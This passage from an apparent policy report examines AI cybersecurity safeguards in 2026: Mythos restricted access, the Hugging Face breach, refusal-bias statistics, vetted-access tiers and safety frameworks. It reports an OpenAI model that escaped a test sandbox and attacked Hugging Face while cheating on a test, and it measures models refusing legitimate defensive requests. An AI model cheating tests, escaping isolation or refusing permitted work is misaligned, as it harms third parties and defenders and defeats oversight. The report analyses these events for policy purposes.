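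Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI but found that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

Even with a steady share, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled if the total did, from perhaps 700 to 1,400. But if the flaws in Anthropic's ledger were typical, attackers would exploit only about 70 of the 5,083. Fixing those 70 in time would do more good than fixing the other 5,000, but defenders can't be sure which ones they are. The US cybersecurity agency CISA now tells federal departments to deal first with flaws in exposed systems, flaws already under attack, and flaws that attackers could exploit automatically or use to do serious damage.

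In June, Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck, and that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Many partners were already using Mythos Preview to write the repairs. Judging by the ledger, this did not seem to have helped most open-source maintainers by November.

### Uren's case that the dispute is moot

In June, Tom Uren applied his argument against relying on safeguards to Mythos. He wants governments to put less effort into export bans and strict safeguards, and to harden computer systems for a time when anyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop.

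Uren gives three reasons. First, free models were close behind the best hosted ones. Kimi 2.5 came out about two months after Opus 4.5 and performed competitively on structured security tasks, though it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Second, ordinary criminals don't need the best model. Uren thinks the hacker in Addis Ababa could have automated the same attacks with a version of Qwen running locally. The third reason is the dual-use problem described earlier.

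Aspen Digital adds that the software around a model also matters. The security researcher Niels Provos reproduced findings like those of Mythos by connecting ordinary Claude models to a program that organised their work. This weakens the case for withholding one model, although reproducing a known result can be easier than finding it first.

Uren was partly wrong about timing in June and closer to right by November. Through the summer, Mythos Preview gave defenders a capability that attackers couldn't download. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since removed most of that advantage, at least for attackers who can afford the hardware, but it is too large to run on the desktop computer Uren had in mind.

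The dual-use problem is a weaker objection to Project Glasswing than to refusals. Anthropic chose organisations whose identity and work it already knew, rather than trying to infer an unknown user's intentions from the wording of a request.

The main weakness in Uren's argument is that it treats restricting models and hardening systems as alternatives. Hardening takes months or years, because defenders have to find and confirm each flaw, write a fix and get users to install it. If attackers get the same model on the first day, they can search for flaws while defenders are still doing this. Delaying attackers' access by a few months lets defenders start first, which can be worthwhile even if everyone knows when the delay will end.

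The comparison holds only if people act on the warning, so Uren seems right to emphasise hardening. If thousands of flaws are found but not repaired, much of the time gained by restricting the model is wasted. The restriction also prevents organisations outside the programme from using the model to protect themselves. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need advanced tools like this, but Glasswing had about 200 members in June. A small hospital or water company benefits mainly when its suppliers fix their products and it installs the updates. Aspen Digital argues that the US government should concentrate on giving such organisations tools, training and help with sorting real flaws from false alarms, instead of limiting access to models.

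The fixes at Mozilla and elsewhere show that defenders used some of the delay. To judge whether they used enough of it, outsiders would need to know when Anthropic found each serious flaw, when the maintainer repaired it and when most users installed the repair. The key figure would be the share of serious flaws that users were safe from before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out. Anthropic made part of this check possible in April, when it published cryptographic hashes, which work like digital fingerprints, of many flaws that it couldn't yet describe. Once it releases the details, anyone can confirm that it knew about those flaws by then.

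Records of real attacks would help too. If the organisations in Project Glasswing suffered fewer break-ins through software flaws than similar organisations outside it, that would count in the programme's favour, although its members probably had better security to begin with.

A more direct test would be to run Kimi K3.1 Pro on versions of widely used programs from before April and from November. If it found many serious flaws in the old versions and few of them remained in the new ones, defenders would have fixed them before attackers had a downloadable model that could find them. If nearly all remained, the delay would have achieved little for the people who use those programs.

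## The Hugging Face breach: when safeguards refuse the defenders

Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing in advance. Most other defenders have to use public models, whose safeguards can block their work as well as an attacker's. In July 2026, OpenAI models, including an unreleased one, broke into Hugging Face's systems while being tested with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work.

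### From hosted models to GLM-5.2

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew which models had attacked it. Its AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to examine more than 17,000 recorded events and work out what the attacker had done, which credentials it had reached and which of its actions were decoys.

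Hugging Face first tried hosted models from commercial providers it didn't name. The analysis required sending them large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The company then ran GLM-5.2, Zhipu's open-weight model, on its own computers, which also kept the attacker's data, including the credentials in it, inside the company. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later timeline that dates the recorded attack to 9–13 July. According to that timeline, GLM-5.2 also helped decipher most of the attacker's encrypted code.

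OpenAI's (2026) account, published on 21 July, is consistent with this. Hugging Face was already containing the attack and using open models to reconstruct it when OpenAI's staff contacted the company. OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.

Neither company has said how long the refusals delayed Hugging Face. Hugging Face wrote that AI let it do in hours what would usually take days, but that doesn't show how much faster it would have been without the refusals. It wrote on a Thursday that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so the failed attempts, the switch and the first analysis took at most about four days in total. The refusals probably delayed it by hours. A company with no other model ready, and nobody who knew how to run one, could have been delayed much longer.

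Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports two reactions from before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former lead official on AI, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that during an attack defenders can't have their tools refusing to examine malicious code or their accounts being flagged. Delangue's business depends on open models, but Hugging Face said in its own disclosure that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own hardware.

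Sacks's conclusion doesn't follow from this case. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that might have stopped the attack, so the breach shows that safeguards can hinder defenders but not whether they stop attackers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the safeguards on its public service would have detected the attack as unsafe. If so, an outsider trying the same attack with an ordinary account would have faced safeguards that were absent from the test.

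### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem more widely by analysing 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, so every refusal was a mistake.

| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
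| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model | 6.6% |
| With security terms such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such terms | 11.2% |
| With a sign that the work was authorised | 21.8% |
| Without such a sign | 11.6% |

The models refused requests containing security terms 2.72 times as often as requests without them. They refused most often on some of the most useful defensive work, rejecting 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% of those about analysing malware.

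They refused no requests about analysing logs, the work that the hosted models blocked for Hugging Face. One likely reason is that Hugging Face's logs were full of working attack code. Another is that developers have since added separate filters around their models that may be stricter than the refusals trained into the models of 2024.

Models refused more often when students said that they were on the defending team or that the exercise was authorised. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to treat such claims as a trick, since attackers often make them. The hacker in Addis Ababa made the same claim in 2026, and newer models mostly accepted it. A model can't check the claim, so it may refuse a defender or help an attacker. The analyst at OALABS Research who studied that hacker's logs doubts that even people can reliably tell authorised testing from a real attack.

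The finding about authorisation rests on few cases. Based on the published percentages, about 120 of the requests contained security terms, and roughly ten of those also mentioned authorisation. Campbell and colleagues report that the models refused half of this smaller group, the highest rate in the study, but that is only about five refusals.

They also removed the mention of authorisation from refused requests and retried them, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This supports their explanation, but a model sometimes answers a request it refused the first time. Since they retried only the refused requests, chance alone could have lowered the rate. Retrying the original wording as well would have shown how much the rate falls by chance.

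The overall rate is probably too high. The researchers counted refusals with a program that looked for typical phrases, such as "I'm unable to". When three of them checked 200 responses by hand, they counted 35% as refusals, while the program flagged 50%. The program flagged only 12.2% of the full set, so the 200 responses can't have been typical, and the overall rate can't be corrected by scaling it down in the same proportion.

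All three models date from 2024, and each conversation contained a single request. A person can rephrase a refused request and try again. Campbell and colleagues worry more about automated defence, where an AI agent may run into a refusal and leave a system exposed without anyone noticing.

More recent reports suggest that the problem persists, though none gives a figure. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes high refusal rates for many defenders across the leading models. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng writes that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused security requests from his team. Fable 5 flagged a request to scan a program called OpenWorker for weaknesses.

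### Bianco's "safety penalty"

David Bianco argues on the Cisco Talos blog that defenders face a "safety penalty" that attackers avoid. Most security teams can't afford to run a leading model themselves, so they rent one, and when it refuses a request, an analyst has to do the work by hand. Attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse. Bianco thinks the penalty was reasonable when hosted models were far ahead, but he thinks open-weight models have since closed most of the gap. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in how companies set up their defences.

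Bianco is right that attackers can choose models that rarely refuse, such as GLM-5.2. But the claim that attackers face no burden conflicts with Bianco's own description of running a model privately. Getting the chips can take months, the initial cost is high, and few security teams have the specialists. An attacker who wants to run a large model privately has the same problems. Renting hardware makes this easier for attackers and defenders alike.

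Attackers who stay with hosted models also have to replace any accounts that are banned, and they leave evidence with the developer. Bianco also writes that state-backed groups moved to private models after AI companies banned them, but that remains unproven.

Timing puts defenders at more of a disadvantage. An attacker can spend weeks choosing and testing a model before starting, while a defender may first learn of a refusal in the middle of an attack. Defenders can avoid much of this by having a free alternative model ready, which limits how much a safeguard can hinder them, just as it limits the barrier to attackers in the cost model. Some defenders won't be able to use one because their employers allow only certain models.

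Bianco's proposed remedies all give defenders a model they control. In one, software automatically sends refused requests to a less restricted model. The platform for biologists that Anthropic banned worked in much the same way, so displacement can help defenders as well as people a developer wants to stop. Bianco also advises security teams to record how often their models refuse them. Published records from enough teams would show the size of the penalty far better than a study of 2024 models can.

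### What vetted users get

AI companies prefer instead to check who the user is and then relax the safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". In October, Anthropic opened a programme with three tiers, which absorbed an earlier scheme for security professionals. OpenAI has offered two tiers since August, under the name Daybreak.

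| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
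| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | General models with fewer safeguards, for defensive work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Models trained for security work, which refuse less |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the application process. An individual shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants for the Red Team tier also need evidence of their work, such as a testing accreditation or public credit for discovering a flaw. Anthropic and the US government review applications for the Specialized tier together. Every tier still prohibits extortion and the mass destruction of data, among other things.

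OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results from a test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% in the Blue tier. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available in the Red tier, answered 95.0%. Its predecessor, whose refusals had drawn complaints from security researchers, had answered 57.3%.

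The Blue tier removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's trained refusals remain for these requests. The tier could still help with ordinary defensive work such as investigating a break-in, which the test didn't cover. Hugging Face needed help with that kind of work, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparable figure for it.

Users' reports are mixed. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes running into Anthropic's new safeguards in April while doing authorised attack work. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) had a request blocked in the morning and got approval from Anthropic the same afternoon. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps told OpenAI that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose to publish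 that comment, so it probably isn't typical. Anthropic warns that approved users will still have some requests refused by mistake.

The best sign that vetted defenders benefit comes from Glasswing, whose partners found at least 129,000 confirmed flaws between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many of these they would have found with a public model.

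### New risks from vetted access

An approved account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, and criminals already steal and resell access to Claude. Anthropic therefore requires members of its programme to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will stop accepting long-lived keys even in the lowest tier. OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys since September. These rules prevent some thefts and limit how long some stolen keys work, but they can't stop an approved employee from misusing the model, so the companies rely on monitoring to deal with that.

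OpenAI also warns that a model with reduced safeguards may do something harmful without anyone intending it. This happened in the breach, when GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The Blue tier offers the same model without its outer filters, though OpenAI had reduced the model's refusals further for the test. OpenAI tells customers to run security work in isolated environments, away from sensitive systems and the open internet. It had isolated its own test too, but the models got out through a previously unknown flaw.

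### Who is left out

Anyone who applies only after an attack has begun may get access too late. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days, which is nearly half the length of the attack on Hugging Face, about four and a half days. Anthropic and OpenAI both had programmes by then, and Anthropic was offering its earlier scheme free to professionals whose defensive work its safeguards had blocked. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI has said whether Hugging Face had applied to any programme before the attack. SANS, a security training organisation, argues that a process for granting exceptions cannot replace a model that defenders have already tested.

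Approval doesn't solve the confidentiality problem either. Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. A company investigating a break-in may not want to send stolen passwords and customer records to anyone. Hugging Face considered it an advantage that its evidence never left its own systems.

Independent researchers can join only the lowest tier of Anthropic's programme. A small testing firm that is less than a year old and has no accreditation or public record of discoveries can't meet the evidence requirements for the Red Team tier. People on Anthropic's free plan can't join the programme.

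The US government also influences who gets the strongest tools. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that in June only customers approved by the Trump administration could use GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI agreed to this as a temporary step but said it shouldn't become the long-term default. The restriction ended, but the government still helps review Specialized applications. A power company outside the US that wanted Specialized access to test its own grid would therefore depend partly on the US government's judgement.

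A small hospital with no security staff is unlikely to apply to any of these programmes. It could hire an approved security firm, whose staff may use Claude on a client's behalf if Anthropic has separately approved that service. The hospital would receive the finished work but couldn't query the model itself. To avoid the delay, it would have to hire the firm before an attack.

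## Whether one developer's promises change what other developers do

Refusals, bans and vetted access exist only where a developer has chosen to adopt them. Developers have been making public promises since 2023, so there is now some evidence on whether rivals and lawmakers adopt such promises or competition leads developers to abandon them.

### How companies kept their White House promises

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July, and eight others signed in September. Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased weights from theft and report publicly on what their models could do. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

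In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They accepted only evidence the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every question and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

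| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 | 53.3% |
| The seven that signed in July 2023 | 69.0% |
| The eight that signed in September 2023 | 44.6% |
| Apple | 13.3% |
| The six members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74.4% |
| The ten non-members | 40.7% |

OpenAI came first with 83.3%, and no company passed on every question.

The companies that signed in July scored higher than those that signed later, but probably not because they signed earlier. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off, and Inflection, a July signer, scored only 36.7%. The other six July signers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signers' business already fitted the commitments better, in which case the scores partly measure what those companies would have done anyway.

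Some of the points were easy to get. A company that made no audio or image models could pass all four questions about labelling AI-generated media, which were worth 13 percentage points. Every company got credit for describing its models' capabilities, which also helps to advertise them.

Companies did much worse on promises that would give outsiders access or cost money without attracting customers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government. Half of the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights, and the average score there was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the scores it reports for individual companies.) Some of the 11 hardly develop models, and others may have had protections they preferred not to describe.

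The study has no comparison group of companies that never signed, and no data on which practices were already in place before the promises. It can therefore show that the companies had publicly documented about half of what they promised, but not that the promises caused any of it.

### Who has written a safety framework

The 16 companies that signed up in Seoul in May 2024 made a more specific promise, which was to write safety frameworks. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least 12 companies with frameworks in November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. Williams and Freund also counted 12 in early 2026, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI. Even if all 12 had signed in Seoul, four signatories would still have had no framework.

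The UK government listed Zhipu and xAI as signatories of the Seoul promise, but the promise doesn't seem to have constrained either company much. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 without a safety framework, and xAI gave Grok only a tiny safety team.

A framework doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. Google DeepMind has a framework, but FAR.AI's random attacks defeated the safeguards on Google DeepMind's model much more easily than those on Anthropic's, except in biology, where the frameworks are most specific. Bengio and colleagues identify Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the leading developers that strengthened their biological safeguards in 2025 as a precaution. This is roughly what their frameworks called for.

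### Exceptions for when a rival has no safeguards

Safety frameworks have had exceptions from the start. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked on the original idea with Holden Karnofsky in 2023. Its first post about it suggested that a cautious company might keep developing AI if reckless rivals left it no better option, as long as it openly admitted that its work was no longer safe.

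Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, broadened the exception to cover any case in which Anthropic found that another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund point out that this made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, although many readers thought they were firm.

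OpenAI followed in April 2025. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* states that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this line at the time. To make an adjustment, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. It can lower its requirements only for the type of capability concerned.

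Staying more protective than the rival is a weak condition if the rival has no safeguards. Almost any filter would be more protective than GLM-5.2. The condition that actually limits OpenAI is that its change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but this is also the hardest condition to check from outside. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, a company could argue that its own safeguards no longer prevent much, and the cost model would support that argument. But the downloadable model is usually somewhat weaker or harder to run, so the argument is easy to overstate.

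OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using this clause. It has its internal committee consider the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever the committee decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't require a special announcement for this step, so a rival's careless release could lower the standard without anyone outside the company noticing.

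Capable open-weight models were arriving every few months in 2026, so OpenAI could have made a case for relaxing its safeguards. It strengthened them for Astra instead, which is modest evidence that companies won't readily use clauses that let them relax safeguards.

### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic made the most radical change to its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, when it dropped the commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had applied that commitment to training as well as release, which implied that the company would pause if it couldn't make a model safe enough.

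It was not the first loosening, as the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic allows six months instead of three between full assessments of models it has kept improving after training |
| March 2025 | It drops a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one |
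| May 2025 | It no longer requires its security standard to stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | It drops the implied promise to pause, and adds regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
| April 2026 | It adds that it may consider pausing even where the policy doesn't require it |
| July 2026 | It must show the full risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular clearance |

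Some of these changes were sensible: Anthropic found, for instance, that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. But the May 2025 change is awkward, because the company began applying the stricter protections that same month. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that jailbreaks were the more likely route to misuse.

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the February revision, gave the fullest defence of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky argues that the old policy had begun to distort the company's judgement. If Anthropic concluded that a model had crossed the next threshold, it might have to stop work for years, so staff were under great pressure to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky felt this pressure personally, but doesn't think it led staff to make unreasonable decisions.

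The next level of protection, defending the model weights against state-backed thieves, also looked unachievable. Anthropic's leaders thought that within two years their models could plausibly reach the thresholds that would require it. The research institute RAND has judged that the highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is currently impossible.

Karnofsky doubts that a pause under the old policy would even have alarmed governments into acting, as its defenders could argue. He thinks the evidence would have been too ambiguous. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer show that the biological risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, after considerable research, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. A company that paused because of such evidence might have seemed to be raising a false alarm, and some of its rivals would have welcomed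 the chance to overtake it.

Anthropic was blunter with the press. It told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Karnofsky put more weight on flaws in the policy's design. The two explanations are compatible, because a promise that makes sense only if rivals make it too is badly designed when they don't.

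### What Anthropic now promises about its rivals

The new policy has three commitments that depend on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, and delay its own model until it does.
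- If a competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strict protections that it could relax if rivals were lax. It now starts from more modest ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

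The first two commitments may rarely apply. They cover only models that could replace or greatly speed up the work of large, top-level research teams. The first also requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which would be hard to get when developers are only months apart. The second requires strong evidence about all competitors, so it no longer applies if even one company is reckless. The third is the most likely to make a difference, because it applies whenever one company finds a cheap improvement.

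Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later came to see it more favourably. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that a report admitting to high risk while justifying a release would cause much less alarm than a pause, which would have been a credible warning to governments. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. In the revision's favour, Anthropic kept all its existing protections, and they prefer an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep.

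Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider safety promises from any AI company worthless. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always reserved the right to change the policy, but accepts that the company let people believe the policy was more binding than it was.

The revision changed nothing immediately for attackers, because the safeguards stayed in place. But it is important evidence for the critics on whether promises bind developers, because Anthropic kept its promise while the required protections were manageable and withdrew it when the next set looked likely to stop the company from competing.

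### When companies did hold back

Anthropic's most visible act of restraint in 2026, withholding Mythos Preview, had little to do with its framework. Williams and Freund note that the February revision of the framework removed references to cyber operations, which had only ever been under assessment. The current thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not hacking, so none of them required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview six weeks after the revision.

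OpenAI's framework covers hacking, and Astra's Critical rating triggered its requirement for safeguards during development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company paused about two weeks of training aimed at preparing models for release and put its largest training run on hold. It also required new monitoring for training models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This adds about 20% to the computing needed, a substantial burden for a company often constrained mainly by computing power.

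OpenAI had not been running that monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any rule of the form "if the model is dangerous, then protect it" has this weakness, because the protections apply only once the company recognises the danger. OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite the framework.

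Accounts also conflict over who applies the framework inside OpenAI. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists.

In February, Karnofsky had written that no leading AI company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI's pauses are only a partial counterexample, because they were short and came after one of its models broke into another company.

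By late November OpenAI was making much the same argument as Anthropic. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI proposed shared rules because a company that holds back alone can lose ground. Under these rules, developers would have to show that their safeguards work before exceeding agreed limits, though the proposal did not specify the exact limits.

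### From voluntary promises to law

California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to write frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, and to publish at least part of them. Anthropic counts these laws among its policy's successes, and Williams and Freund agree that the laws built on the voluntary frameworks.

The laws include only the less demanding part of the idea. Karnofsky notes that legislators have come nowhere near requiring specific, ambitious protections, or a pause under certain conditions. In the current political climate, they care a great deal about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down, so they find it much easier to require something companies already do than something no company does.

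This supports the defenders' view that voluntary practice can prepare the way for law, but it also gives companies influence over how strict the law will be. If no company is willing to pause, legislators may conclude that a compulsory pause is unrealistic. Karnofsky considered this objection to the February revision and replied that governments might instead learn that they can't leave safety to the companies. So far the laws have mostly required companies to disclose what they do.

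Even so, the law has made OpenAI address more risks than its own framework covers. This is clear from a comparison of that framework with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the Californian and European rules:

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as severe | Death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
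| Manipulating the public | Removed in 2025 | Included |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | A subject for research only | Included, though the main safeguards are for biology and chemistry |

The document the law requires sets a far lower threshold for deaths than OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from that framework in April 2025, saying it didn't meet the definition of severe harm, and handled it through usage rules and investigations. Thirteen months later, manipulation appeared in the legally required document. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and relies mainly on monitoring after release, so the practical effect may be small at first. But the law has at least made the company publish an account of the risk, which its own framework no longer included.

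Anthropic also keeps a separate document for its legal duties. This separation lets companies set ambitious voluntary goals without making each one a legal obligation. It also lets them weaken their voluntary policies while still complying with the law.

### Imitation, law and self-interest

Anthropic says that its safety policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones within a few months. The timing is consistent with that claim, and no law required the companies to adopt these policies. But Karnofsky and METR were also promoting the idea in 2023, and OpenAI credits METR's proposal in its governance framework, so the companies may have been following the same advice instead of copying one another. A voluntary norm still spread, although Anthropic's example may deserve less of the credit.

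The growth in 2025 is harder to interpret. Companies that published their first frameworks that year did so after the Seoul promise, but also while the EU was completing its code and California was debating its bill. A company that expected new laws to require a framework soon had good reason to write one early.

Outside assessment may be spreading in the same way. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described assessments with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI might have copied Anthropic, but a month is a short time to arrange access for four organisations. Both companies also had trouble with their models that year and needed to reassure the public.

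The best evidence that a promise changed a company's behaviour comes from the biology filters. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025, before the Californian and European requirements applied, even though they were expensive and annoyed some paying customers. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic wouldn't have achieved the same resistance to jailbreaks without something very like its policy. Engineers had to build the filters into every product and keep them fast and cheap, other staff had to handle complaints and exemption requests, and partners that offered Claude had to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, and the written policy gave them a shared goal that the company's leaders had publicly endorsed.

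Publishing an account of the protections helped keep them in place. When someone at Anthropic proposed loosening a filter or granting an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next report.

Karnofsky helped to invent the policy, and so has an obvious interest in showing that it worked. But the same essay criticises much of the old policy, which makes the praise more believable. Karnofsky isn't sure the biology filters were worth so much effort, and thinks the focus on protecting model weights may have led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security, which suggests that a public promise can make a company work hard on the wrong thing.

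Without the early promises, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably still have built some protection against biological misuse, since none of them would want its model linked to an attack. They would also have banned hackers and fraudsters, who harm their business. But the filters for biological misuse would probably have come later and been weaker, and legislators would have had no working example to write into law.

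Other developers' promises seem to have had much less effect on companies that cared less about safety. xAI restricted Grok's image tool only under outside pressure, nearly two years after the Seoul summit. Moonshot filtered hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, but it is unclear whether the company was following other developers' example, anticipating regulation or protecting its reputation. To separate these motives, researchers would need to record when each company introduced each protection, and compare companies that made a promise with similar ones that didn't.
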